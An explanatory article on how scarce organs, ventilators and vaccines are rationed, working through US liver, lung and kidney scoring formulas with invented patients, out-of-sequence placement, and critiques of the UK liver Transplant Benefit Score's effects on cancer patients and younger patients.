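# AI decision support and fixed priority rules in rationing organs, ventilators and vaccines

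## How scarce treatment is rationed, and where people and software decide

Rationing in medicine means deciding who receives a treatment when there isn't enough for everyone it could help. Donated organs are always scarce, and ventilators and vaccines run short for weeks or months in epidemics. Most health systems try to decide in advance with a codified rule, a written and published rule that sets who is eligible and in what order patients are treated. The alternative is case discretion, which leaves a clinician or official free to decide a single case on its own facts, though real systems use both.

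When several patients are medically compatible with a donated kidney, the process between the donor's death and the operation has six steps: eligibility, scoring, ranking, offer, acceptance or override, and record. Hospitals rationing ventilators and governments rationing vaccines follow much the same process, with some steps shortened. Organ allocation runs continuously. About 100,000 people are on the US transplant list at any time, most of them waiting for a kidney, and surgeons performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026). Giving a kidney to one patient therefore means that another goes without. The supply also depends on how people see the rules. *A Staff Working and Discussion Paper*, written for a US bioethics council, repeats a warning that people may be reluctant to donate if they think allocation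 is unfair.

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which Congress created through the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984, writes the organ allocation rules (Congressional Research Service, *Organ Procurement and Transplantation*, 2025). The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, oversees the OPTN. A nonprofit, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), runs the matching software under a contract extension that ends no later than December 29, 2026, according to UNOS (2026). In the United Kingdom, a single public body, NHS Blood and Transplant, sets the allocation policies with advice from specialist committees and runs the matching.

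### From eligibility to record

Patients must pass two rounds of screening before their priority scores count. First, a transplant hospital must agree to put the patient on its waiting list. Hospitals differ about whom they will accept, so a patient turned down by one may get a transplant through another. The second round comes when a donor appears. Under the policies of the OPTN (2024), the matching computer removes everyone whose blood type or body size rules out the organ. Hospitals' own settings remove more people, for instance by capping how many mismatched antigens (tissue markers that the immune system may attack) a patient can accept. Patients must also have consented in writing before they receive offers of kidneys above 85% on the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI), a 0 to 100% scale on which a higher figure means a shorter expected life for the organ.

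Scoring then converts facts about each remaining patient, such as time spent waiting or severity of illness, into points or a category. Ranking sorts the patients by those points or categories to produce the match run, the computer-generated list of compatible waiting patients for one donated organ. OPTN policy forbids any use of certain facts in allocation, including race, sex, religion, financial status and citizenship.

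An organ procurement organization (OPO), the regional body that recovers organs, must offer them to hospitals in the order of the match run. A hospital has one hour from the first notification to refuse or enter a provisional yes. Once the OPO has supplied the full donor information, the hospital of the top-ranked patient has an hour to give its final answer. Hospitals further down that entered a provisional yes have 30 minutes when their turn comes. If a hospital misses the limit, the OPO may move on to the next patient. The time limits matter because a kidney deteriorates outside the body, and a long run of refusals can make it less useful to the patient who finally receives it.

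A person then accepts or overrides the result. An override is a human decision that departs from a rule or a tool's recommendation. If the first patient's surgeon accepts and the operation goes ahead, the outcome follows the rule and there is no override.

Federal rules require hospitals to report their reasons for refusing an organ, as HRSA (2025) reminded the OPTN in a letter, and OPOs enter a code for each patient they skip. Reviewers later check allocations for compliance, under procedures that the OPTN and the agency have since tightened, according to HRSA's *Notice of Change in Monthly Routine Allocation Review*. The codes matter because anyone who later wants to know whether skipping patients saved organs or only favoured certain hospitals has to work from them.

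The process for ventilators has fewer steps and is more local. Patients are eligible if they need breathing support to survive, the ranking covers one hospital or region, and a triage officer usually does the OPO's job. Ventilators, unlike kidneys, also raise the question of whether a hospital should take one away from a patient and give it to another. Vaccine programmes mostly rank broad groups, such as people over a certain age or in certain jobs, rather than scoring individuals.

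### Four aims and two patients

The US regulation on allocation shows how much a rule has to carry at once. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation of organs*, policies must seek the best use of organs, avoid wasting them, avoid futile transplants, promote patients' access and rank patients "from most to least medically urgent". The preamble to the 1999 version, in the Federal Register (1999), put the purpose more briefly, as the most equitable and medically effective use of organs. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, list the principles that ethicists usually name: maximizing benefit, treating individuals equally, giving priority to the worst off, and promoting instrumental value. Instrumental value means favouring people who will go on to help others, such as nurses in a pandemic, and it comes up far more with vaccines than with organs. With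 that set aside, most rules combine four aims:

- **Urgency** puts first the patient who will die or suffer serious harm soonest without treatment.
- **Expected benefit** puts first the patient who stands to gain most from the treatment, usually in added years of life.
- **Equal treatment** gives every eligible patient the same claim, so that a queue or a lottery decides.
- **Priority to the worst off** favours whoever has fared worst. Some people read this as the sickest patient today, which makes it nearly the same as urgency. Others look at the whole life, which favours the young and those who have been ill since childhood.

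Two invented patients, Ruth and Daniel, are both compatible with the kidney.

| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 66 | 32 |
| Expected life without the kidney | 1 year | 10 years |
| Expected life with the kidney | 4 years | 20 years |
| Years gained | 3 | 10 |
| Time on the waiting list | 5 years | 2 years |
| Kidney failure began at age | 61 | 15 |

Urgency favours Ruth, who has a year left, while expected benefit favours Daniel, who gains more than three times as much. Equal treatment favours Ruth if it means a queue, but neither patient if it means a lottery. Priority to the worst off could favour either, because Ruth has the worse prospects but Daniel is much younger and has been ill for more than half his life.

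A rule that combines aims has to give each of them a weight, and the weights can decide who gets the kidney. Suppose a committee scores urgency as 100 divided by the years a patient would live without the kidney, and benefit as 10 points per year gained. Ruth then has 100 points for urgency and 30 for benefit, and Daniel has 10 and 100. If urgency carries a weight *w* and benefit the remaining 1 − *w*, Ruth's total is 30 + 70*w* and Daniel's is 100 − 90*w*. The totals are equal at *w* = 0.4375, so Daniel wins by 64 to 58 if urgency has 40% of the weight, and Ruth wins by 65 to 55 if it has 50%. The patients' medical facts are the same in both cases, and the committee can't determine the right weight by running more blood tests.

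How patients are ranked also depends on the organ. Dialysis can keep kidney patients alive for years, but no machine can replace a failed liver for long. The regulation calls for ranking patients by urgency but allows other ways of setting priority when technology can sustain life. Real score formulas are more elaborate than Ruth and Daniel's, but someone still had to choose the weights.

### Three kinds of override

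Suppose Daniel ranks first on the match run, but Ruth, a few places below him, gets the kidney. This could result from a permitted exception, a refused offer or a breach of the rules, and the record of who received each organ would look the same in all three cases.

A permitted exception is a departure that the rule itself provides for. The best-known form is exception points, extra priority granted on request when the standard score understates a patient's need. US liver patients have a score called MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which uses blood tests to estimate the risk of dying without a transplant. When a disease threatens a patient's life without showing up in those tests, the hospital can ask for a higher score. Some requests meet standard criteria in the policy, while others go to a national review board. If the board doesn't decide within 21 days, the patient gets the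 score the hospital asked for. OPTN policy also lets a hospital transplant an organ into someone who did not appear on the match run, provided it documents why. Acceptable reasons include donation to a named person and preventing waste.

In a refusal, by contrast, the hospital declines an organ offered to its own patient under the rule. The Code of Federal Regulations requires allocation policies to preserve a transplant program's ability to turn down an offer. The OPO then offers the organ to the next patient, so the order is still followed. Refusals can still move many organs down the list. Syed Ali Husain, a kidney specialist at NYU Langone Health, told the Associated Press that one large study had found about a 16-fold difference between centers in how quickly a patient gets a transplant. He said this was partly because some surgeons have more experience with difficult kidneys, such as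 those from older and sicker donors. So Daniel might lose this kidney because his surgeon is cautious, while a bolder surgeon at another hospital might have accepted it for him.

The remaining kind of departure, which the rule does not allow, is out-of-sequence placement of organs. This means giving an organ to someone lower on the match run without first offering it to those above. US officials call it allocation out of sequence, or AOOS, and OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* defines it as an offer, acceptance or transplant that deviates from the match sequence and is inconsistent with policy. It is usually defended as a way to avoid wasting organs. An OPO that expects a long string of refusals goes straight to a hospital likely to say yes, so Ruth gets a kidney that might otherwise have gone to nobody, and Daniel's hospital never hears about it.

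This often differs from a permitted exception mainly in who acted and under what authorization. The federal regulation's wastage clause allows an organ to go to a different patient in an emergency, but the health department advised the OPTN that the clause gives this power to transplant centers, not OPOs. Similarly, OPTN's 2024 policies let participating members depart from the normal order under any expedited placement protocol approved by the network's executive committee, with monitoring of the share of transplants going to children, women and nonwhite patients. HRSA's later compliance notice, *Staying Compliant*, told OPOs that no such variance was approved, so offers that an approved protocol would have allowed were violations.

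Records don't always show whether there was a sound reason to skip a patient. Organ procurement organizations can explain a skip with the code "Other, specify", and the share of organs skipped under that code has risen substantially since 2021, according to the Health Resources and Services Administration.

OPTN policy deliberately leaves some choices to the OPO, so making them does not override the rules. For example, when an OPO has a liver to place alongside a heart or lung from the same donor, and two patients meet the criteria for the combination, the OPO may choose between them.

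### Where software comes in

A decision support tool is software that scores, ranks, predicts or recommends while a person formally makes the decision. In rationing, software can compute patients' scores, advise people when to depart from the ranking, or choose between patients directly. The word "algorithm" is used for all three, though they are very different jobs.

Software has long been used to compute allocation scores. The federal regulation, as FindLaw reproduces it, describes the OPTN's match program as a set of computer instructions that compares donor data with patient data and ranks the patients "according to OPTN policies". The OPTN defines an "organ allocation algorithm" as a collection of ranked classifications, where a classification is a group of patients with similar characteristics in a given area. The OPTN prints these ranked classifications on paper. Most allocation algorithms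 are fixed formulas of this sort. The same inputs always give the same order, and processing more patients does not change the formula.

A learned model differs from a fixed priority rule. Its internal numbers come from fitting the program to past cases, and many modern models have far too many of them for anyone to read. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since several organ scores also contain coefficients that statisticians estimated from earlier patients' records. But officials publish those coefficients and keep them fixed until the next policy change. The list of changes in HRSA's *Policies* includes a refit of the KDPI without race and hepatitis C, in force since October 2024, and a 2021 update of the patient group on which the lung score is based. Each took effect on a set date as an amendment to the rules. A patient who objects to their place in line can therefore object to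 a published formula and to the board that adopted it.

Software can also advise when to depart from the ranking, at the later stage when the kidney is being offered. A model might use the donor's data to estimate the probability that every hospital near the top of the list will refuse the kidney, and recommend offering it early to a hospital that accepts such organs. This doesn't change the match run, but an OPO that follows the recommendation without an approved variance is placing the kidney out of sequence, however good the prediction. A tool that advises Daniel's surgeon whether to accept the kidney carries much less legal risk, because the surgeon may refuse it anyway.

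A system that chooses directly between patients combines scoring and ranking in one step. Dickerson and colleagues tested nine language models (AI systems trained on text that answer questions in words) on such choices. In one experiment, the models saw pairs of invented patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and had to name the one who should get the kidney. The researchers wanted to probe the models' value judgments, not evaluate clinical allocation policy, but the experiment shows how far such a choice can differ from a match run. Under the regulation, priority rankings should be expressed, as far as possible, through objective and measurable medical criteria, and the number of dependents is not a medical criterion. A language model that gives weight to dependents therefore applies a different standard from the official ranking, even when both put the same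 patient first.

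## How organ scores turn patient data into a place in line

Because the OPTN publishes its formulas, anyone with a patient's test results can work out the score by hand. US liver allocation depends mainly on one prediction, lung allocation on a weighted sum of eight attributes, and kidney allocation on a long list of categories, with points that rank patients within each.

### Livers: a prediction from five blood tests

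The MELD score reflects a liver patient's risk of dying within three months, on a scale from 6 to 40. Bilirubin is a pigment that a failing liver doesn't clear, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and albumin is a protein that the liver makes. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, and sodium tends to fall in advanced liver disease. The OPTN adopted the score in 2002, added sodium in 2016 and moved to the present version, MELD 3.0, in July 2023. For patients registered as adults, OPTN policy sets this formula:

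MELD = 6 + 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 (137 − sodium) − 0.24 (137 − sodium) ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 11.14 ln(creatinine) + 1.85 (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 (3.5 − albumin) ln(creatinine)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so doubling INR adds 6.3 points whether it goes from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 4. Women receive an extra 1.33 points because earlier versions of the score understated their risk.

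The formula limits the lab values it uses. Bilirubin, INR and creatinine values below 1.0 count as 1.0, so an unusually good result can't subtract points. Creatinine above 3.0 counts as 3.0, and so does the creatinine of anyone who had at least two dialysis treatments in the week before the test. The formula also keeps sodium between 125 and 137 and albumin between 1.5 and 3.5.

Take an invented patient, Elena, whose results all fall inside the limits.

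| Term | Elena's result | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | 6.00 |
| Female | yes | 1.33 |
| Bilirubin | 4.0 mg/dL | 6.32 |
| Sodium | 132 mmol/L | 4.10 |
| Sodium and bilirubin together | | −1.66 |
| INR | 1.8 | 5.34 |
| Creatinine | 1.5 mg/dL | 4.52 |
| Albumin | 2.5 g/dL | 1.85 |
| Albumin and creatinine together | | −0.74 |
| **Total** | | **27.06, rounded to 27** |

If Elena's kidneys get worse and her creatinine doubles to 3.0, with everything else unchanged, her total rises to 33.51, which rounds to 34. If it doubles again to 6.0, she stays at 34 because of the 3.0 ceiling. Without the ceiling, she would score 40, the maximum. The OPTN lowered the ceiling from 4.0 when it introduced MELD 3.0, according to OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation*.

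The two "together" terms correct for overlap in what the tests predict, and they can give odd results at extreme values. Low albumin normally adds points, but at the creatinine ceiling it subtracts a fraction of a point. So if Elena's albumin then fell from 2.5 to 1.5, her total would slip to 33.35 and her score would drop from 34 to 33, even though she would be no healthier.

Elena's score also depends on her hospital reporting new blood results on time. An adult with a score of 25 or above needs new results every seven days, and they can be at most two days old when the hospital reports them. If the hospital misses the deadline, Elena drops to her previous lower score and eventually to 6. For patients with certain kinds of sudden liver failure and less than a week to live, the hospital may apply for a separate emergency status that doesn't depend on the score.

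MELD measures only urgency, so Elena's score doesn't include an estimate of how long she would live with a new liver. The UK's Transplant Benefit Score, by contrast, ranks patients by how much longer a transplant is predicted to help them live.

### Lungs: a weighted sum

US lung allocation puts urgency and survival after the transplant into one number, the lung Composite Allocation Score, along with six other attributes. The calculation has two parts. A rating scale first turns each attribute into a figure between 0 and 100%. The computer then multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results:

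Score = (weight × urgency rating) + (weight × survival rating) + … + (weight × distance rating)

The weights add up to 100, apart from rounding. HRSA's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score*, updated in May 2026, lists the current weights. According to HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect*, the OPTN board raised the weight on distance from 10 to 15 that spring and cut all the others in proportion. The older weights can therefore be calculated from the current ones.

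| Attribute | Weight before | Weight now | Who gets the most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 25 | 23.61 | Patients likely to die within days |
| Survival after transplant | 25 | 23.61 | Patients likely to live at least five years |
| Childhood registration | 20 | 18.89 | Anyone registered before turning 18 |
| Distance ("placement efficiency") | 10 | 15.00 | Patients at or near the donor's hospital |
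| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 | Type O, who can accept the fewest donors |
| Antibodies | 5 | 4.72 | Patients whose antibodies rule out nearly all donors |
| Height | 5 | 4.72 | Patients whom few donors' lungs would fit |
| Prior living donor | 5 | 4.72 | Anyone who once gave an organ |

The board acted under an emergency procedure to shorten the distances lungs travel. HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026) invited public comment until July 3, by which time the new weights were already in use.

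The same kind of statistical model predicts both urgency and survival. It starts with a survival curve for a baseline patient and adjusts it up or down using facts about the real patient. The guide's example is a 51-year-old with emphysema who needs two liters of oxygen a minute at rest and can walk 800 feet in six minutes. Each fact gets a coefficient. For instance, age adds 1.44 to the total, and walking distance subtracts 0.80. The total is 1.12, and raising *e* to that power gives 3.06, which becomes an exponent on the baseline curve. If the baseline patient has a 99% chance of being alive on a given day, this patient's chance is 0.99 to the power 3.06, or about 97%. Adding up the daily chances over a year gives the expected number of days alive without a transplant. The survival forecast works the same way over five years.

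A rating scale then converts days into a percentage. The scale is a straight line for survival but a steep curve for urgency: the rating is (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1)/24, where *d* is the expected number of days alive in the coming year. Someone expected to live 10 days gets 5.2 more points than someone expected to live 40, while the difference between 300 and 330 days is worth only 0.4 points. HRSA says the curve is meant to magnify differences among the patients least able to wait for another offer.

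Two invented lung patients, Amina and Peter, differ only in urgency and distance from the donor. Amina is sicker, but her hospital is 520 nautical miles away, and Peter's is 40.

| | Amina | Peter |
|---|---|---|
| Expected days alive in the next year without a transplant | 200 | 320 |
| Urgency rating | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Distance rating | 73.0% | 98.4% |
| Points on these two attributes, distance weight 10 | **10.7** | 10.3 |
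| Points on these two attributes, distance weight 15 | 14.2 | **15.2** |

At the old weight Amina is offered the lungs first, and at the new weight Peter is. The order flips when the distance weight passes about 11.3. (The comparison uses the present distance scale throughout. The board replaced two older scales at the same time, so the real ranking before the change could have differed a little.)

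### Kidneys: categories first, then points

Kidney allocation still uses the older design, in which patients fall into ordered categories and points rank them only within each category. The donor's KDPI determines which list of categories applies.

The KDPI is based on a risk index that combines the donor's age, creatinine, height, weight, diabetes, high blood pressure, death from a stroke and death by loss of circulation. For a 55-year-old donor of 170 cm and 80 kg with normal creatinine and high blood pressure, who died of a stroke while the heart was still beating, the terms add up to 0.356. The index is *e* to that power, or 1.43, compared with 1.00 for a similar 40-year-old without the high blood pressure or the stroke. The KDPI is the share of donors in a recent reference group whose index is no higher than the donor's. The OPTN updates the reference group every year, so an identical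 kidney can get a different KDPI if the mix of donors changes.

The best kidneys, those with a KDPI of 20% or less, have 43 priority categories. Patients whose antibodies would attack the tissue of almost every donor come first, starting with those within 250 nautical miles and then those anywhere in the country. Nearby prior living donors come next, followed by nearby patients who were registered as children and those classed as medically urgent. Nearby patients in the top 20% for expected survival after a transplant are in category 28, and most other nearby patients wait until category 39.

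Expected survival comes from a score called EPTS (Estimated Post Transplant Survival), which uses only age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier organ transplant. A lower score means a longer expected life. Suppose Ruth and Daniel, the two kidney patients from the previous section, have been on dialysis since their kidneys failed (five years for Ruth and 17 for Daniel), and neither has diabetes or an earlier transplant. Ruth's raw score is then 2.49 and Daniel's is 1.24. The OPTN converts these to percentiles, and if Daniel is in the top 20% and Ruth isn't, he will be offered an excellent kidney well before her, however many points she has. EPTS predicts total years after the transplant, not the years gained by having one, and the two can differ a good deal for a patient who does well on dialysis.

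For a kidney with a KDPI of 30%, for example, expected survival is not considered, so Ruth and Daniel fall into the same category and are ranked by points. A patient earns one point per year of waiting. A full match on HLA-DR, one of the main tissue markers, earns two points, and a half match earns one. Patients whose hospital is within 250 nautical miles of the donor get up to two more points. Suppose Ruth has a full match and her hospital is 25 miles from the donor, while Daniel has no match and his hospital is 200 miles away.

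| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 5.0 | 17.0 |
| Tissue match | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Distance | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | **8.8** | **17.4** |
| Total if waiting counted only from registration | 8.8 | 2.4 |

Daniel joined the waiting list only two years ago, but US policy backdates an adult's waiting time to the start of dialysis. This protects patients whose doctors were slow to refer them. Under "first come, first served", Daniel is ahead of Ruth if "come" means starting dialysis, but behind her if it means joining the list. If his doctors had registered him at 17, he would be in the category for childhood registrations and would have reached the better kidney even sooner.

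Ruth gets no points for her one-year prognosis. To count as medically urgent, a kidney patient must have run out of usable dialysis sites in both arms, both legs and the abdomen, and two specialists must sign a statement confirming this. But a patient whose antibodies make them incompatible with practically all donors gets 202.1 points, equivalent to two centuries of waiting.

### From match run to operating room

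Daniel's place on a match run applies to only one donor. The computer works out the KDPI from the donor's latest values before it screens and sorts the patients, and ties on points go to whoever registered earlier. It makes a new list for the next donor, and Daniel may be 3rd or 300th on that one.

The OPO then sends out offers, and the time limits described earlier matter most once the kidney is on ice. If the OPO offered a kidney to 100 patients one at a time and each reply took the permitted 30 minutes, the offers would take 50 hours, far longer than most surgeons would want a kidney to stay cold. Real match runs go faster because several hospitals can enter provisional answers at once and one hospital can refuse for many of its patients together. Still, the list is often long. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, examined 21,574 kidneys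 from 2016–2019 and 2023–2025, leaving out donors whose records showed out-of-sequence placement. Hospitals accepted 65.5% of the kidneys within the first 100 offers. The rest were accepted later or not at all. Nearly 30% of all kidneys recovered in the United States in 2023 were never transplanted.

If Daniel's hospital accepts the kidney, the OPO can still make backup offers to patients below him, because transplants sometimes fall through. For example, his hospital's laboratory might find that the donor's tissue type differs from the one on file and that Daniel can't safely receive the kidney. The OPO may then continue down the original list, ask the OPTN for help, or generate a new match run for the released kidney. The new run measures distance from Daniel's hospital, where the kidney now is, instead of the donor's. Ruth, who had 1.8 points for being close to the donor, could lose most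 of them, and another patient near Daniel's hospital could move past her. By then the kidney has been on ice for hours longer, and the hospitals that receive the new offers may be less willing to take it.

### Measured, predicted and chosen

Elena's creatinine is a measurement, so another laboratory that repeated the test should get about the same result. The same is true of distance, height and blood type. Doctors still have some influence over the inputs. For example, when they decide to start a liver patient on dialysis, the score counts the patient's creatinine at the maximum value.

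Amina's 200 days are a predicted average for patients with her characteristics. HRSA warns users of its online lung calculator that the tool can't accurately predict how long any one patient will live. But people can check predictions against what happened and correct them. The OPTN did this when it added sodium and then albumin to MELD, and a statistician could, in principle, remove the oddity that lowers Elena's score by a point when her albumin falls.

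The weights are choices, like the one in the invented formula for Ruth and Daniel. Registering before 18 is worth 80% of the maximum for urgency. In one of the guide's worked examples, a 16-year-old expected to survive 347 of the next 365 days without a transplant gets 0.17 points for urgency and 18.89 for having registered young. In another, a 69-year-old expected to survive 200 days gets 3.23 points for urgency. There are respectable reasons to favor the teenager, but they concern fairness between young and old rather than facts about lungs. Similarly, prior living donors get four points on most kidney lists, equal to four years of waiting, in return for their donation rather than because of a medical prediction.

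The choice of time horizon looks more technical than the choice of weights, but it can also favor some patients over others. A longer horizon favors the young, even if no rule states a preference for youth. The previous lung score counted survival only over the first year after the transplant, while the current one counts five years. If kidneys had a similar survival rating, and the forecasts of four years for Ruth and 20 for Daniel with a transplant were certain, both would get 100% with a one-year horizon. With a five-year horizon, Ruth would get 80% and Daniel 100%. With a 20-year horizon, Ruth would get 20% and Daniel still 100%.

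Some of the numbers are chosen at least partly for technical rather than moral reasons. A cap can be there because very high test results are rare and a model fitted to few cases is unreliable, and the weight on distance partly reflects damage to lungs in transit. HRSA's guide attributes the shapes of the rating scales to "data analysis or value judgements", without always separating the two. Whatever the reason for the cap that keeps Elena at 34, it gives her no higher priority for urgency than a patient with half her creatinine.

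## Unequal effects of organ scores, and attempts to correct them

A formula can apply to every patient in the same way and still leave some groups worse off. The data may be flawed, as when a blood test makes one group look healthier than it is. The prediction target, the quantity a model forecasts, may differ from what the policy is meant to achieve. Or the numbers may be sound, but the people who wrote the rule chose an outcome that the losing group rejects. Critics of the UK liver score have raised all three complaints.

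### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

Until March 2018, donated livers in the UK went to transplant centers by geographic zone, and each center offered them to its own patients according to need. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the national list that replaced this arrangement aims to gain more years of life from donated livers and reduce deaths among people waiting. The Transplant Benefit Score ranks most adults on that list.

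The score comes from two statistical models, which Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, call M1 and M2. M1 forecasts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list without a transplant. M2 forecasts how long the same patient would survive after receiving the liver on offer. Both count only the next five years, and the score is the difference:

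Score = M2 (expected days alive in the next five years with this liver) − M1 (expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant)

As in US lung allocation, the expected days are the sum of the patient's chances of being alive on each day. A patient with 1,600 expected days with the liver and 300 without it scores 1,300, and ranks above someone with 1,600 and 900, who scores 700. The models use 21 facts about the patient, including age, diagnosis and number of tumors, and seven about the donor, according to slides NHS Blood and Transplant used to introduce the scheme. Because the score depends partly on the donor, the ranking can change from one liver to the next.

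The designers could have used either model alone. Ranking by M1 puts patients with the least time left first, which planners call need, while ranking by M2 favors those likely to live longest after a transplant, which they call utility. Allen and colleagues simulated both rankings and the combined score on registrations that the models had not seen, and found that the combined score did best when judged by deaths on the list and years lived. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* explains that the UK judges such schemes by survival from the day a patient joins the list. Counting from the operation would leave out everyone who died waiting.

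The score applies only to livers from donors who died by brain death, which make up about half of all donated livers according to the British Liver Trust, a charity. When a donor's heart has stopped, the liver goes to the nearest transplant center, where doctors choose the patient case by case. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* describes another exception. Of the livers that reach non-urgent adults on the national list, one in ten goes by random draw to a separate group of patients with unusual liver conditions. Time spent waiting decides the order within that group.

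### Tumors that lowered a patient's priority

The first problem with M1 affected patients with liver cancer. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) added a tumor to simulated patients with chronic liver disease and changed nothing else. M1's forecast of survival without a transplant roughly doubled for a small tumor or several tumors, and rose by about half for a large one.

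The score subtracts M1, so patients who are expected to survive longer on the waiting list get lower priority. Suppose a patient is expected to live 1,500 days with a transplant and 400 without, for a score of 1,100. If a small tumor doubles the forecast without a transplant to 800 days, the score falls to 700. In the scheme's first three years, excluding a pause during the COVID-19 pandemic, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score. They were 58% more likely than patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated (95% confidence interval 22% to 106%).

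The likely cause is that the scheme used separate equations for patients with and without cancer, each fitted to a different group of people. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues suggest in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other respects. This is plausible because a tumor can get someone onto the list while their liver still works fairly well. Each equation may describe its own group adequately, but comparing results between them can still be meaningless. Finding the problem required running the same patient through both equations, because reading the coefficients wouldn't have exposed it.

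According to a reader's comment on the article by Narayanan and colleagues, Raj and colleagues defended the score in a reply in *The Lancet*, arguing that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. Stable livers could explain why cancer patients in the records lived longer on the list, but not why adding a tumor to an unchanged liver should lengthen anyone's life. The risk of recurrence after surgery is a reason to lower M2, the forecast with a transplant, rather than to raise M1. The fault came from joining two sets of data that didn't describe comparable people.

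### The five-year limit

The complaint about age starts with the fact that the models predict only a limited time ahead. In a simplified example, two patients, Frank and Maya, are waiting for the same liver, and everyone knows how long each would live.

| | Frank, 64 | Maya, 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 1 | 3 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 12 | 40 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 11 | **37** |
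| Gain counted over 5 years | **4** | 2 |
| Gain counted over 10 years | **9** | 7 |
| Gain counted over 20 years | 11 | **17** |

With the limit at five years, Maya's gain of 37 years counts as two, and Frank gets the liver. Raising the limit to ten years would not help her, because both patients would still outlive it with a transplant. Both would be credited with the same ten years, so the ranking would depend only on how long each would live without a transplant. Maya overtakes Frank once the limit passes 14 years. Real forecasts are probabilities, so the switch would be more gradual, but a modest extension might still disappoint the people asking for one. They include the seven patient organizations behind PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), which asked officials to consider giving more weight to years of life beyond the limit.

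According to Narayanan and colleagues, the designers chose five years because they had five years of data. In 2015, well before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the limit would understate the benefit to younger people. It also pointed out that long waits cause young people to lose careers and families, which neither model includes.

In 2024, the researchers who had examined cancer modelled the effect of age on the UK score. They combined synthetic data with the records of patients assessed in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, of whom 1,808 had complete data and were ill enough to qualify for the list. By the usual measures, patients aged 60 and over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49, and both groups had a median MELD 3.0 score of 18. The UK score still gave the older group almost twice the benefit.

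| Median forecast, in days | 60 and over | 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

(Medians don't subtract exactly, so the bottom row is slightly off the difference between the other two.)

The two groups' forecasts with a transplant differ by only 26 days, while their forecasts without one differ by 598. Nearly all of the older group's advantage therefore comes from M1, the forecast without a transplant. The forecasts with a transplant are so close partly because of good screening. Doctors list only patients whom they expect to live at least five years after a transplant, so a forecast that stops at five years varies little among them. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, although the argument for adopting it was that it would measure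 benefit.

The Edinburgh modelling also raises doubts about M1. Older people with liver failure may well die sooner than younger people with the same blood results, but the gap between 263 and 861 days is very large, and the researchers cautioned that biases in waiting-list data could distort it. Patients leave those data when they get a transplant, so nobody learns how long they would have survived without one. If doctors used to transplant the sickest young patients quickly, the data on those left waiting would make young patients' risk look lower than it is. Narayanan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care.

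The UK measures the severity of liver disease with a blood-test score called UKELD, and patients normally need at least 49 to join the list. In the modelling, some older patients with a UKELD below 49 could reach a benefit score likely to get them a liver, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. That somewhat overstates the modelling, in which young patients who were desperately sick could still get priority.

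### Longer waits and fewer deaths

Before the national scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. By 2023 the gap between younger and older patients had grown to 156 days, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. Despite the headline, the gap had grown about fourfold, not the wait itself. One of the younger patients was Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had been on the list for two years. She found that doctors couldn't override the score and that she had nowhere to appeal, as Narayanan and colleagues recount.

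Nigel Heaton, a liver surgeon, told the BBC that his younger patients deteriorate while they wait, which makes a successful transplant less likely, and that some die without one. For someone who can survive it, a longer wait isn't by itself a worse outcome.

However, Allen and colleagues reported that in the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, survival from the day of listing improved and survival after transplant got no worse. Later figures from NHS Blood and Transplant's ninety-month review are less impressive. The table shows outcomes for non-urgent adult patients one year after they joined the list.

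| Year of joining (from March) | Died or removed as too ill | Transplanted | Still on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 11% | 65% | 19% |
| 2015/16 | 10% | 67% | 18% |
| 2016/17 | 11% | 71% | 14% |
| **National scheme begins** | | | |
| 2018/19 | 6% | 74% | 16% |
| 2019/20 | 8% | 70% | 19% |
| 2020/21 | 12% | 61% | 20% |
| 2021/22 | 9% | 59% | 27% |
| 2022/23 | 9% | 60% | 25% |
| 2023/24 | 8% | 61% | 26% |

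(The remaining patients left the list for other reasons.)

The year with the fewest deaths also had the most transplants, so some of the early improvement may have come from a larger supply of livers. Since the pandemic, fewer patients have received a transplant within a year than under the old system, but a somewhat smaller share have died or become too ill for one, which counts in the score's favor. Most of that advantage disappears after two years. Of those who joined the list in 2022/23, 12% had died or become too ill by then, compared with 12% to 14% before the scheme. Nobody knows how the old system would have performed with so few transplants. These figures also can't separate the effect of the score from that of moving to a national list, which Narayanan and colleagues suggest may explain part of the gain.

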